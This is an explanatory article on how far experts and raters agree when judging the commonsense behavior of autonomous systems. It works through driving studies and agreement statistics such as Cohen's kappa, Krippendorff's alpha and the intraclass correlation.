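# How Much Experts Disagree About Commonsense Behavior in Autonomous Systems

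## What is commonsense behavior in an autonomous system, and who judges it?

Commonsense behavior in an autonomous system means making decisions that competent people in the field would find sensible in the situation, including when no written rule settles the matter. Automated cars, self-steering ships, software that sorts emergency patients and software that helps direct air traffic all have to make such decisions. Developers often test these systems by asking experienced people whether the system chose well. These tests are reliable only to the extent that the people asked agree with each other.

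In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from academia and six from industry, with an everyday traffic scene that shows the difficulty. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if it keeps its speed. A cyclist ahead is travelling at half that speed, and solid double yellow lines forbid crossing in either direction. No safe passing zone is in view, but the opposite lane is empty for now. The car can stay behind the cyclist for as long as the lines last, or cross them to pass.

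Read strictly, the law requires staying behind the cyclist. Many jurisdictions point to the rules of the road as a description of good driving, as Bin-Nun, Derler and colleagues note in *How should autonomous vehicles drive?* (2022). But Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, in *Being good (at driving)* (2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo and three universities, quote a scheme in which law is only one of four layers. Physics limits what a driver can do, law fixes what a driver must do, advisory guidance covers what a driver should do, and social norms describe what drivers tend to do. The layers are usually consistent, but they may conflict behind the cyclist, where physics permits a pass that the law forbids.

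California's regulations allow for such conflicts by requiring a manufacturer to certify that its car complies with the vehicle code except when a departure is necessary to enhance the safety of the occupants or other road users. The passenger's meeting clearly does not qualify. It is harder to say whether a pass could ever qualify, because a long crawl behind the bicycle might tempt drivers further back into worse maneuvers, but crossing the lines puts the car where oncoming traffic may appear. Someone still has to judge whether the exception applies.

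Crash statistics do not settle the question either. A car that waits and a car that passes will both nearly always reach the office without hitting anyone, so their records look the same. Crashes also depend on more than the driving. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues list infrastructure, geography and the distance to emergency medical services among the other causes. They open their paper with Henry Bliss, the first person to die in a car crash in the United States, who stepped off a New York streetcar in 1899 into the path of a car. The city had no traffic code until 1903, and the driver was charged with manslaughter and acquitted. The death alone does not show whether the driver should have slowed beside the streetcar or Bliss should have looked. Counting other events instead of crashes is also unreliable, since hard braking can indicate bad driving but is also a common way to avoid a collision.

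Evaluators therefore ask people to judge the system's decisions. A rater is anyone who does this in a study, whatever their background. A domain expert is someone qualified and experienced in the practice being judged, such as a deck officer, a triage nurse or an air traffic controller. Many raters are not domain experts, and they may not be even when a study has "expert" in its title. The 18 specialists in the cyclist interviews, for example, were 13 researchers, three consultants, an engineer and a psychologist. They know a great deal about automated vehicles, but that is a different qualification from being a professional driver or a driving examiner.

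Ground truth is the set of answers that evaluators treat as correct when they score a system. Sometimes it is easy to write down. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* gives a classic test item in which a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because it was too big, and the system must work out what was too big. Few people would dispute that the answer is "the trophy." But a developer who enters "stay behind the cyclist" in an answer key is recording their own view.

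### Will, should and acceptable

For the same scene, raters can be asked to predict what the car or driver will do next, recommend what it should do, or judge whether something already done was acceptable. People often mix up these questions, and the answers can differ a good deal.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues borrow a distinction from social philosophy between empirical and normative expectations. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what people will do, and mostly come from experience. Normative expectations are beliefs about what people ought to do. Most road users expect other drivers to speed, for example, but the norm is still to drive at a safe speed based on the posted limit. An evaluator who used people's predictions as ground truth would therefore reward a car for speeding.

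The wording of a question therefore matters. Suryana and colleagues describe their interviews as gathering recommendations for what automated vehicles should do, but their first question about the cyclist asks what all the traffic participants "will do next." A specialist could honestly answer that the car will pass while believing that it should not.

Acceptability is a looser standard than recommendation. Suppose ten raters watch the cyclist scene, and six recommend waiting while four recommend passing. All ten might still find either choice acceptable. Or the four might find waiting timid but acceptable, while the six find passing unacceptable. A tally of preferred actions would be the same in both cases, but the difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to put the car on the road.

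Judgments of commonsense behavior also vary by region. According to Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, a lane change that drivers in one region consider an aggressive cut-off may be normal, even necessary, in another.

### The proposal to test cars for common sense

*From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known argument for making common sense part of vehicle testing. Its six authors came from psychology, engineering, law, reinsurance and a technology company. They wrote about driving behavior more broadly and how a regulator might examine it, whereas much of the earlier debate on the ethics of automated cars had dealt with unavoidable crashes in which the car must choose whom to hit.

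They point out that a driving test covers only a small part of what driving requires, and that society presumes, "rightly or wrongly," that a person who passes will handle the rest with common sense. They argue that an automated car probably should not enjoy that presumption, and should have to demonstrate its common sense as an integral part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road. They want its behavior to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, which they shorten to SPRUCE.

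Instruments can measure some of these qualities. An engineer can measure how sharply a car brakes, for example, and use that as a partial measure of comfort. But a car is reasonable only in somebody's opinion. If half the examiners would fail a car for crossing the double yellow lines and the other half would fail it for crawling behind the bicycle, no car can satisfy them all, however well it is designed. A test of common sense therefore depends on examiners agreeing enough that a car would get the same result from any of them.

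The proposal does not require a single right answer for every scene. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* quotes its statement that "more than one engineering solution is probably viable" for the commands that take a car from one place to another. If more than one maneuver is also acceptable, examiners need to agree only on which behavior is unacceptable. This assumes less about people than expecting them to agree on one right answer, and is more plausible, but it is still an assumption.

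Fraade-Blanar and colleagues consider SPRUCE among the clearest of the many descriptions of good driving in the research literature. Other authors have called for drivers who are courteous, assertive, empathetic, fuel-efficient or compliant, qualities that are hard to combine in a single situation. The review finds no consensus on which characteristics are best, partly because the best choice depends on the circumstances. It also cites interviews by Roy and Liersch (2013), which suggested that drivers considered a good driver to be one who drove as they did.

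The asymmetry also creates a problem with the examiners that the proposal leaves open. They are human drivers, and if nobody has tested human drivers for common sense, nobody knows how much of it they share.

### How common is common sense?

Nobody has run that test on drivers specifically, but researchers have measured how far people in general share common sense. Common sense is usually defined as truths so self-evident that they need no justification. This is hard to measure because the definition is circular: common sense is what sensible people believe, and sensible people are those who have common sense. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, avoided the circle by making no assumption about who is sensible. They collected 4,407 short claims and recruited 2,046 members of the public, not selected for expertise, through Amazon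 Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 50 randomly drawn claims, for a total of 102,300 ratings, or about 23 per claim. The two main questions were whether they agreed with the claim and whether they thought most other people would.

Two quantities come out of the answers. Consensus measures how far opinion on a claim departs from an even split. If p is the share of people who agree with the claim, then, as Liu (2024) sets out in the slides *Whiting and Watts (2024)*,

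consensus = 2 × |p − ½|

so that a 50–50 split scores 0 and unanimity, for or against, scores 1. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. The score for the claim, which the authors call its commonsensicality, is the square root of consensus times awareness. A claim has to do well on both counts to score highly.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, work through an example from the same data. Of 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country," 19 agreed, so p is 86 percent and consensus is 73 percent. Twenty-one of the 22 expected most others to agree, so awareness is 95 percent. The claim scores 83 percent. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up," which gives a consensus of 14 percent. On this scale, a panel in which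 three out of four raters approve a decision would have a consensus of only 50 percent.

Scores varied widely between claims, with plain factual statements about the physical world scoring highest. Nguyen and colleagues put the average gap between facts and opinions at 9.4 points. Age, gender, education, income and political leaning made little difference to how closely a person's answers matched everyone else's. According to Liu's summary, social perceptiveness and critical reasoning made more difference.

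Whiting and Watts also measured how many people share a whole set of beliefs, rather than a single belief. They looked for the largest share of the population whose members all give the same response to at least a given fraction of the claims. No one had rated every claim, so they trained a statistical model on the real ratings to fill in the missing ones, according to *Commonsensicality*, an account from Watts's own laboratory, CSSLab. In a sample of 50 claims, about 8 percent of people shared the same responses to a quarter of the claims, and close to zero percent did so for half of them. Liu adds that the researchers considered even this an overestimate, since their model tended to exaggerate agreement.

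A large majority can agree on each claim in a set while almost nobody holds the majority view on all of them. If 80 percent of people give the same response to each of 12 claims, and the responses are independent, only 7 percent give the majority response to all 12. This explains some of the drop in agreement across multiple claims, so the data do not require as strong a conclusion as Whiting's suggestion to Knowledge at Wharton that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own." The arithmetic is also more useful for thinking about autonomous systems, because a car makes many judgments in a week, and even if most raters would approve of each one, few may approve of them all.

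The level of agreement also depends on the mix of claims. More than a third came from news articles, political campaign emails and aphorisms, where people might be expected to differ. People would have agreed much more on a set of claims about physical facts such as gravity.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same claims and ratings to rank 35 language models against the 2,046 people. Each model answered the two questions, and its score combined how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly. The models averaged 71.9 percent. The best model scored 82.3 percent and outscored 64.5 percent of the human participants, while 25 of the 35 scored below the median person. Many of these models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old, so their ranking is a poor guide to current systems. The human results remain more relevant. People's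 scores vary so much that a developer who reports that a system has reached "human performance" needs to say which part of the human range it reached.

The researchers also split the human participants into random halves, scored every claim separately in each half, and compared the results. The correlation averaged 0.60, where 1 would mean that the halves ranked the claims identically. The researchers interpreted this as evidence of how much common sense differs between people. The figure partly reflects those differences, but it also reflects the small number of raters, only about a dozen per claim in each half. With so few raters, chance alone would lower the correlation below 1, and adding raters would raise it even if nobody's opinion changed.

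All of these people judged sentences, not decisions. In *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?*, Stankovic (2026) distinguishes common sense as a stock of self-evident truths from common sense as the ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations. Passing a cyclist requires the second. It also involves other people's behavior and local custom, and the public agreed least on social questions.

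### Common sense and expertise

Calling a decision common sense implies that nearly everyone would agree with it. If that were true of the car's decision about the cyclist, any adult could judge it, and a panel of experts would be an unnecessary expense. But calling for an expert implies that most people couldn't judge the decision, such as whether a ship turned early enough or whether the patient with chest pain can safely wait. Developers who appeal to the common sense of experts want answers obvious enough for the experts to agree on, even though the questions are too obscure for most people to judge.

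Some professions have their own names for this kind of judgment, such as seamanship and airmanship. Both terms apply to trained professionals and include the ability to depart from the rules when following them would end badly. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues observe that neither has an agreed definition, although both have a longer history than any comparable concept in driving. Driving is harder to classify because so many adults do it and so few have any qualification beyond a license. Some scholars of traffic ethics would combine laypeople's moral intuitions with expert judgment, which *Goodness behind a wheel* describes as a "hybrid" methodology. This approach leaves open what to do when the two groups disagree, or when the experts disagree among themselves.

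The Mechanical Turk figures cannot be applied to a ship's bridge or an emergency department. Common training and a common rulebook might make deck officers agree much more than strangers on the internet do, but years on different ships and in different waters might also leave each officer with firm habits that others do not share. Finding out which effect is stronger requires measuring agreement among officers, nurses and controllers themselves.

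## How is agreement between experts measured?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same judgment. Suppose two driving examiners watch recordings of 100 maneuvers by an automated car and accept or reject each one. If they reach the same verdict on 90, their percent agreement is 90 percent. This figure is easy to understand and useful in practice because it indicates how often a second examiner would have given the same verdict.

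Percent agreement can also be high by chance. If two examiners each accepted a random 93 percent of the maneuvers without watching the recordings, they would still agree on about 87 percent of them. Most other agreement statistics compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they define chance and in the kinds of judgment they can be used for.

### Cohen's kappa

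The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the best-known of these statistics in 1960. Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort the same cases into categories, such as "accept" and "reject":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain chance agreement by imagining that each of the two raters tosses a weighted coin instead of looking at the case. Each coin lands on "accept" as often as its rater accepted. Chance agreement is the probability that the two coins match.

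Kappa therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases. Suppose the 100 maneuvers come from ordinary driving, nearly all of it good. Both examiners accept 88 and both reject two. Each examiner also rejects five that the other accepts, so they disagree on 10, and each accepts 93 in total and rejects seven. The coins would match with probability 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23.

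Now suppose the developer picks the recordings so that about half show bad driving. The examiners both accept 45, both reject 45, and disagree on 10, exactly as often as they did over ordinary driving. The disagreements again split evenly, so each examiner accepts 50. They would agree half the time by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

| | Ordinary driving | Half bad driving |
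|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 88 | 45 |
| Both reject | 2 | 45 |
| Examiners disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 87% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on acceptances | 95% | 90% |
| Agreement on rejections | 29% | 90% |

When bad driving is rare, chance alone would produce most of the agreement. In ordinary driving, two people who labeled maneuvers at random, calling them bad as often as the experts do, would disagree on only 13 in 100, so experts who disagree on 10 do almost as badly as if they were guessing. When half the driving is bad, random labeling would produce 50 disagreements in 100, so 10 is a much better result.

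Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether it is a flaw. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes both positions. Kilem Gwet objects that the formula treats every rating as if it could have been a guess. Two examiners may accept 93 maneuvers because they can see that they are fine, but their kappa score does not reflect that. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when nearly all the cases are alike.

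For testing automated cars, Kraemer's position seems more useful. Of the 12 ordinary maneuvers that at least one examiner rejected, both examiners rejected only two. A developer who relies on examiners to catch bad driving needs to know that these two barely agree on what it is, and the 90 percent agreement figure doesn't show this.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses a different formula for chance agreement. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) compared ten measures in simulations, and AC1 had the smallest typical bias when one outcome was very rare or very common. But AC1 is 0.89 for the ordinary maneuvers, where the examiners agreed on two rejections out of 12, and 0.80 for the half-bad ones, so a reader who saw only AC1 would miss the low agreement on rejections among the ordinary maneuvers.

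It is better to publish the counts themselves, along with the agreement on each verdict:

agreement on rejections = 2 × maneuvers both reject / (rejections by A + rejections by B)

In ordinary driving, if one examiner rejects a maneuver, there is a 29 percent chance (4/14) that the other does too. A developer can make this estimate more precise by adding more bad maneuvers to the test, but the overall agreement will then apply to the selected recordings, not to a normal day's driving.

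### When kappa has no value

If both raters put every case in the same category, chance agreement is 100 percent, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. This happened in an audit of AI benchmarks by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. Two trained coders from outside the research team scored 11 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight features, including whether the benchmark measures how well a model helps its user check an answer. Both coders gave all 11 benchmarks a zero on that feature, so kappa was undefined even though they agreed completely.

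The coders later scored five more benchmarks and disagreed about this feature once. Across all 16 benchmarks they agreed 15 times, but kappa is exactly 0, which on its own would suggest that they had been guessing.

A high kappa can also mislead. The audit reports a kappa of 1.000 across the original 11 benchmarks for another feature, whether users can steer how a model reaches its answer. Only one benchmark had a score other than zero. If one coder had scored that benchmark zero too, the coders would still have agreed on 10 of 11, but kappa would have fallen from 1 to 0.

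Vishwarupe and colleagues handled the undefined coefficient well by printing "undefined" beside the full agreement. In an appendix, *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) lists kappa as 0.00 for two attributes, one on which raters agreed about 13 of 14 models and one on which they agreed about all 14. The zero is correct for the first attribute, but kappa is undefined for the second. The appendix also gives the raw counts and AC1, so readers can still see how much the raters agreed.

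### Weighted kappa

Many judgments have degrees. A triage nurse who puts a patient one level away from a colleague's choice has disagreed less than one who is three levels away, but Cohen's kappa counts both simply as disagreements. Weighted kappa assigns each disagreement a size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average size of observed disagreements / average size expected by chance)

A gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

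The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reprinted the diagnoses of two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans. Both had reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and graded each patient on a four-step scale from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same grade for 43 percent of patients and came within one grade for 86 percent. Those diagnoses give a plain kappa of 0.21, a linear weighted kappa of 0.38 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.52.

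None of these is the true figure. Quadratic weights make sense if near misses are harmless and large errors are dangerous. Plain kappa or linear weights are more suitable if each step changes what happens to the patient. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the ratings, so that they can't pick whichever gives the highest number.

### Panels of raters

With more than two raters, Fleiss' kappa measures agreement as the share of pairs of raters who agree, rather than requiring unanimity or a majority. If five examiners judge a maneuver and split four to one, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so agreement on that maneuver is 60 percent. Observed agreement is the average over all maneuvers. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of all ratings. The two go into the same formula as before.

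Fleiss' kappa suits a panel that sorts cases into unordered categories. It assumes that the raters are interchangeable, with the same probability of choosing any given category, and Vanbelle and colleagues show how this can mislead. In their hypothetical example, five experienced obstetricians read 20 traces of fetal heart rate and mark each as normal or abnormal. Four of them mark between six and nine traces as abnormal, and the fifth marks 12. On average, a pair of obstetricians agrees on 73 percent of the traces, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44. Without the fifth obstetrician, average agreement rises to 88 percent and kappa to 0.74.

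Four of the five experts largely agree, and the fifth has a lower threshold for concern. The single figure of 0.44 could suggest instead that all five differ somewhat. A table of agreement for each pair shows the actual pattern, and it is small enough to publish for most panels.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with several kinds of scale:

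alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff (2011) sets out the calculation in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*. The researcher first lists all the ratings for each case and drops any case with only one rating, since there is nothing to compare it with. The researcher then defines the distance between two ratings. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't, and for numbers it is the squared difference. Observed disagreement is the average distance between ratings of the same case, weighted so that cases with many raters do not count for too much. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the data set, whether or not they belong to the same case.

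In the worked example, four observers rate 12 cases from 1 to 5, and seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Treating the ratings as category names gives an alpha of 0.743, treating them as ranks gives 0.815, and treating them as evenly spaced measurements gives 0.849. The same ratings produce all three values, so a reported alpha means little unless the researcher also says how the ratings were treated.

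Alpha is particularly useful when each person rates only some of the cases, as in the Mechanical Turk study of commonsense claims.

### Numerical ratings and the intraclass correlation

When raters give scores, for example from 1 to 5 for how sensible a maneuver was, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It splits the variation in the scores into parts:

intraclass correlation = variation between cases / (variation between cases + variation between raters + remaining variation)

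Ratings vary between cases because some maneuvers are better than others, and between raters because some people are stricter about everything. The remaining variation comes partly from carelessness and differences of opinion about particular maneuvers.

This version measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency, which leaves out the variation between raters. If one examiner always scores exactly a point below another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is not. Consistency is enough for a developer who wants to know which of two software versions drives better, as long as the same examiners score both. If a car must score at least 3 to pass, the strictness of its examiner matters, so the test needs absolute agreement.

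*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports very low agreement between raters, as measured by intraclass correlation. The researchers built software that answers questions about the inner parts of two neural networks, one that generates faces and one that classifies images. Fifteen people, whom the researchers grouped as beginners, intermediates and experts, rated the answers, nine for each network. The raters scored seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness, from 1 to 5. The single-rater intraclass correlation for absolute agreement averaged 0.066 for the face network and 0.060 for the classifier. However, 78 percent of paired ratings for the face network and 76 percent for the classifier were within one point of each other.

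The researchers' own numbers do not support their explanation that experts were simply stricter than beginners while everyone agreed about relative quality. If that fully explained the difference, which they describe as "a feature, not a bug," the ratings would be more useful than the correlations suggest.

The gap between beginners and experts is too small to explain most of the disagreement. On average, experts scored the face network's answers 0.41 points lower than beginners did. About 46 percent of paired ratings for that network differed by one point and 22 percent by two or more, so the average squared difference was at least 1.3. The squared gap between beginners and experts averaged about 0.2 across the seven qualities. Even if every pair had included one beginner and one expert, the gap would account for no more than about 15 percent of the disagreement about the face network. For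 the classifier, it would account for no more than about a third. Removing that much disagreement would still leave both correlations below 0.1.

Chouman and colleagues also cite Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters order things and is 1 when the orders are identical. Their values were low, at 0.260 and 0.083. These values describe how raters ordered the seven qualities, such as whether coherence beat usefulness, not which answers they thought were better. The paper doesn't report a consistency version of the intraclass correlation, which would have tested the strictness explanation directly. Strictness might still vary between individuals within each group, so it could explain more than the group averages show, but the published figures give no reason to think it explains nearly everything.

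The share of ratings within one point is weak evidence of agreement too. Average scores were close to 4, so most ratings probably fell at the upper end of the scale. Two people who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would match exactly 33 percent of the time and come within one point 78 percent of the time. The real raters matched exactly 32 percent of the time for both networks. Guessing could have produced similar figures, though this does not prove that the raters were guessing.

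The correlations may be low because the answers were all about equally good. The intraclass correlation is low whenever cases barely differ, for the same reason that kappa is low when bad driving is rare. If the answers were that similar in quality, the study cannot show whether the raters would recognize a bad one. Either way, one person's score from this study is a poor guide to which answers were better. Averaging all nine raters' scores raises the correlations only to 0.38 and 0.35.

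### When several actions are acceptable

All of these statistics assume that a rater gives one answer per case. But a rater who sees the car behind the cyclist may think that waiting and passing are both reasonable, and so list both. Researchers then have to decide how much agreement to count when two raters' lists partly overlap.

Suppose Anna accepts waiting and passing, Ben accepts only waiting, and Carla accepts waiting and dropping further back. Exact matching gives no credit to any pair, although all three accept waiting. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed a finer measure for people who label language data:

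MASI distance = 1 − (actions both accept / actions either accepts) × M

M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. Anna and Ben share one action out of two, and Anna's set contains Ben's, so their distance is 1 − 1/2 × 2/3, or 0.67. Anna and Carla share one action out of three, and each accepts an action the other doesn't, so their distance is 1 − 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.89. The extra penalty reflects the idea that Carla's view is different from Anna's rather than a narrower version of it, like Ben's.

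Researchers can use MASI as the distance in Krippendorff's alpha, as *CoLT-Drive* (2026) does for a set of driving scenes. The resulting alpha can be hard to compare with other measures of overlap. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of texts about car equipment, also reports the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Anna and Ben would score 0.67 on Dice but only 0.33 on MASI similarity.

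MASI also doesn't account for which action the raters disagree about. If Anna had accepted waiting and dropping back, her distance from Ben would still be 0.67, although dropping back is harmless and crossing double yellow lines may not be. Safety evaluations benefit from also treating each action as a separate yes-or-no question and reporting how often raters agree that passing is unacceptable.

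### The customary labels

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale from Landis and Koch, who called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They offered no evidence for these cut-offs, which they called "clearly arbitrary" and presented as benchmarks for discussing one example, the two neurologists and their multiple sclerosis patients. On this scale, the neurologists' agreement is fair with plain kappa and moderate with quadratic weights.

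The labels are also easy to apply inconsistently. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the same overall kappa of 0.85 "substantial" in the main text of their benchmark audit and "near-perfect" in an appendix.

A bigger problem is that one scale cannot suit every purpose. According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, how much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the judgments. A kappa of 0.60 might be fine for sorting recordings into a rough order of interest, but it would be worrying if a single examiner's verdict decided whether a car could carry passengers. Kappa also changes with the mix of cases, so *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that values from different studies cannot be compared reliably. For the two examiners judging 100 maneuvers, agreement would be rated "fair" on ordinary driving and "substantial"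 on a selection in which half the maneuvers were bad.

### How precise is the estimate?

Agreement studies are often small, which makes their results uncertain. For the five obstetricians and 20 traces, Vanbelle and colleagues calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 to 0.67, which ranges from slight to substantial agreement. For just two of the obstetricians, Cohen's kappa is 0.69, with an interval of 0.38 to 1.00.

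A hundred cases may not be enough either. The same method gives an interval of about 0.68 to 0.92 for the examiners' agreement when half the driving is bad, but −0.09 to 0.56 for ordinary driving. The ordinary recordings contain so few rejections that a handful of different verdicts would change the result.

Researchers can calculate in advance how many cases they need. Vanbelle and colleagues give an example in which expected agreement is 80 percent and about 35 percent of traces are abnormal. Estimating agreement to within five percentage points would then take 144 traces with three raters, 121 with five or 95 with eight. They also warn that many statistics packages calculate the uncertainty of kappa as if its true value were zero, which tends to make the intervals too narrow.

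More cases do not make up for having few raters. Hundreds of extra traces would show precisely how much these five obstetricians agree, but not whether a sixth would read the traces like the four or like the fifth.

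## How much do driving experts disagree about automated driving?

The 18 specialists who considered the cyclist and the double yellow lines disagreed about what the automated car would do. Some also said what it should do, and nearly all of them wanted it to pass the cyclist.

Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology invited 35 people they knew professionally, found through publication records or heard about from other participants. The 18 who accepted reported an average of more than five years of direct involvement in developing automated vehicles. Their specialties included motion planning, human behavior, ethics and law.

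Before showing the cyclist scene, the researchers asked what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a maneuver. They sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of reason: obeying traffic rules, behaving in ways other road users find fair and courteous, limiting emissions, treating people equally, making good progress, being acceptable to passengers and the public, adapting to local customs, minimizing risk, communicating with other road users, keeping passengers comfortable, watching the road continuously, warning a driver well before handing back control, and not relying on a driver to stay alert. Five of the thirteen came from one specialist each, so the list reflects the range of concerns in the group more than the concerns its members shared.

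The specialists then watched a video of the cyclist scene and predicted what would happen next. Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly thought that its software would obey the law and avoid risk. Those who expected a pass gave more varied reasons, including the passenger's meeting and the discomfort of driving slowly on a road built for higher speeds. But they disagreed less about the software than these predictions suggest. The paper names six specialists who predicted a pass, and five of them described a person taking over the controls. One of the five, a software quality engineer, thought that the car itself would not cross the lines. The researchers mentioned a passenger in their description of the scene but didn't specify whether that passenger could drive the car, so the specialists had to assume an answer. They also made assumptions about the law. A safety consultant in the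 UK expected the car itself to pass, on the grounds that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour.

The researchers asked only for predictions, but some specialists also said what the car should do. Only one, who studies the legal aspects of automated vehicles, wanted it to stay behind the cyclist. At least six wanted it to pass, even across the double yellow lines. They argued that a car stuck behind a bicycle frustrates other drivers, stresses the cyclist and can make the traffic behind it less safe.

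That apparently strong majority includes only specialists who chose to raise the subject. A specialist who thought that the car both would and should obey the law had little reason to add that it should. Suryana and colleagues also describe one of the six inconsistently, saying in their results that the specialist favors a pass and in their discussion that the specialist advocates strict rule-following. Later in the interview, they asked the specialists to rank three options: staying behind, squeezing past within the lane and passing in the opposite lane. Those rankings would give a proper count of recommendations, but the researchers left them for a future paper.

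The paper concludes that the specialists consistently put safety first and treated legal compliance as conditional. But they still disagreed about what the car should do. A motion-planning researcher thought it was safer to stay behind because passing is risky, while a safety consultant thought it was safer to pass because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it. Interviews that asked only about principles would have missed this disagreement.

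### Listing every acceptable action

Raters have to assume less when researchers fix the scene, ask only about the next action and accept more than one answer. *CoLT-Drive*, a paper by NVIDIA researchers, did all three. The researchers took 29 driving scenes and used an image generator to put rare objects in the road, such as dogs and potholes, producing 1,768 images. Three reviewers labeled each image separately, using a shared guide. They also saw the car's recent motion and its route, and listed every acceptable combination of a speed action (keep speed, slow down, yield, creep or stop) and a lane action (keep lane, nudge left or right, or change lane left or right). The paper calls them "human reviewers," which does not imply a professional driving qualification.

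The researchers counted the reviewers as agreeing on an image only if all three lists were identical, so a single extra action on one list made it a disagreement. By this rule, the reviewers agreed on 78.5 percent of the images and disagreed on 380. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with the MASI distance to give partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.825.

| Object in the road | Images | Lists not identical | Alpha |
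|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals | 348 | 20.7% | 0.817 |
| Solid objects, such as ladders | 347 | 18.7% | 0.815 |
| Road hazards, such as potholes | 348 | 35.6% | 0.692 |
| Full blockages, such as fallen trees | 290 | 16.6% | 0.783 |
| Harmless objects, such as plastic bags | 435 | 16.3% | 0.771 |
| All images | 1,768 | 21.5% | 0.825 |

Road hazards made up a fifth of the images but a third of the disagreements. The hazards included oil spills, broken glass, scattered rocks and steel plates, many of which a car can drive over at some risk. The researchers attribute the low agreement to real ambiguity about whether to stay in the lane cautiously, steer around the hazard or stop. A fallen tree across the lane rules out most of these choices, but a pothole doesn't, and its depth is hard to judge from a still image.

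Alpha is higher for all the images together than for any of the five categories because alpha, like kappa, depends on the mix of cases. A fallen tree and a plastic bag call for such different responses that random pairs of ratings differ a great deal, and the reviewers' actual disagreement is small by comparison. For a developer who wants to know how well people agree about potholes, the relevant figure is therefore the potholes alpha of 0.692, not the overall 0.825.

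Even the lower figure may overstate agreement. The researchers chose scenes in which a person could decide on the correct action. They also used a template to propose labels based on the object's type and position, and the reviewers may have leaned toward these proposals if they saw them before making their own lists. The images are also far from independent because they reuse the same 29 roads. Potholes appear in 87 images, so one difference of opinion about potholes could produce dozens of disagreements.

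### Training raters to agree

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked raters for a comparison instead of a list. In their method, FluidTest, a rater sees the path that a recorded car took and a path that driving software proposes, both drawn over camera images of the same scene. The rater answers yes, no or not sure to whether the software's path poses a danger that the recorded path does not.

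Five people rated 151 scenes of unusual situations. The three who were researchers on the project agreed well with each other, with an overlap of 79.31 percent and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7145. The overlap is probably the share of scenes on which all three gave the same answer. It can't be the average agreement between pairs, because chance agreement is at least 50 percent with two possible answers, and an average of 79.31 percent would then give a kappa of at most 0.59. The comparison leaves out scenes that raters marked "not sure," and the team had already removed scenes in which the future was obviously uncertain.

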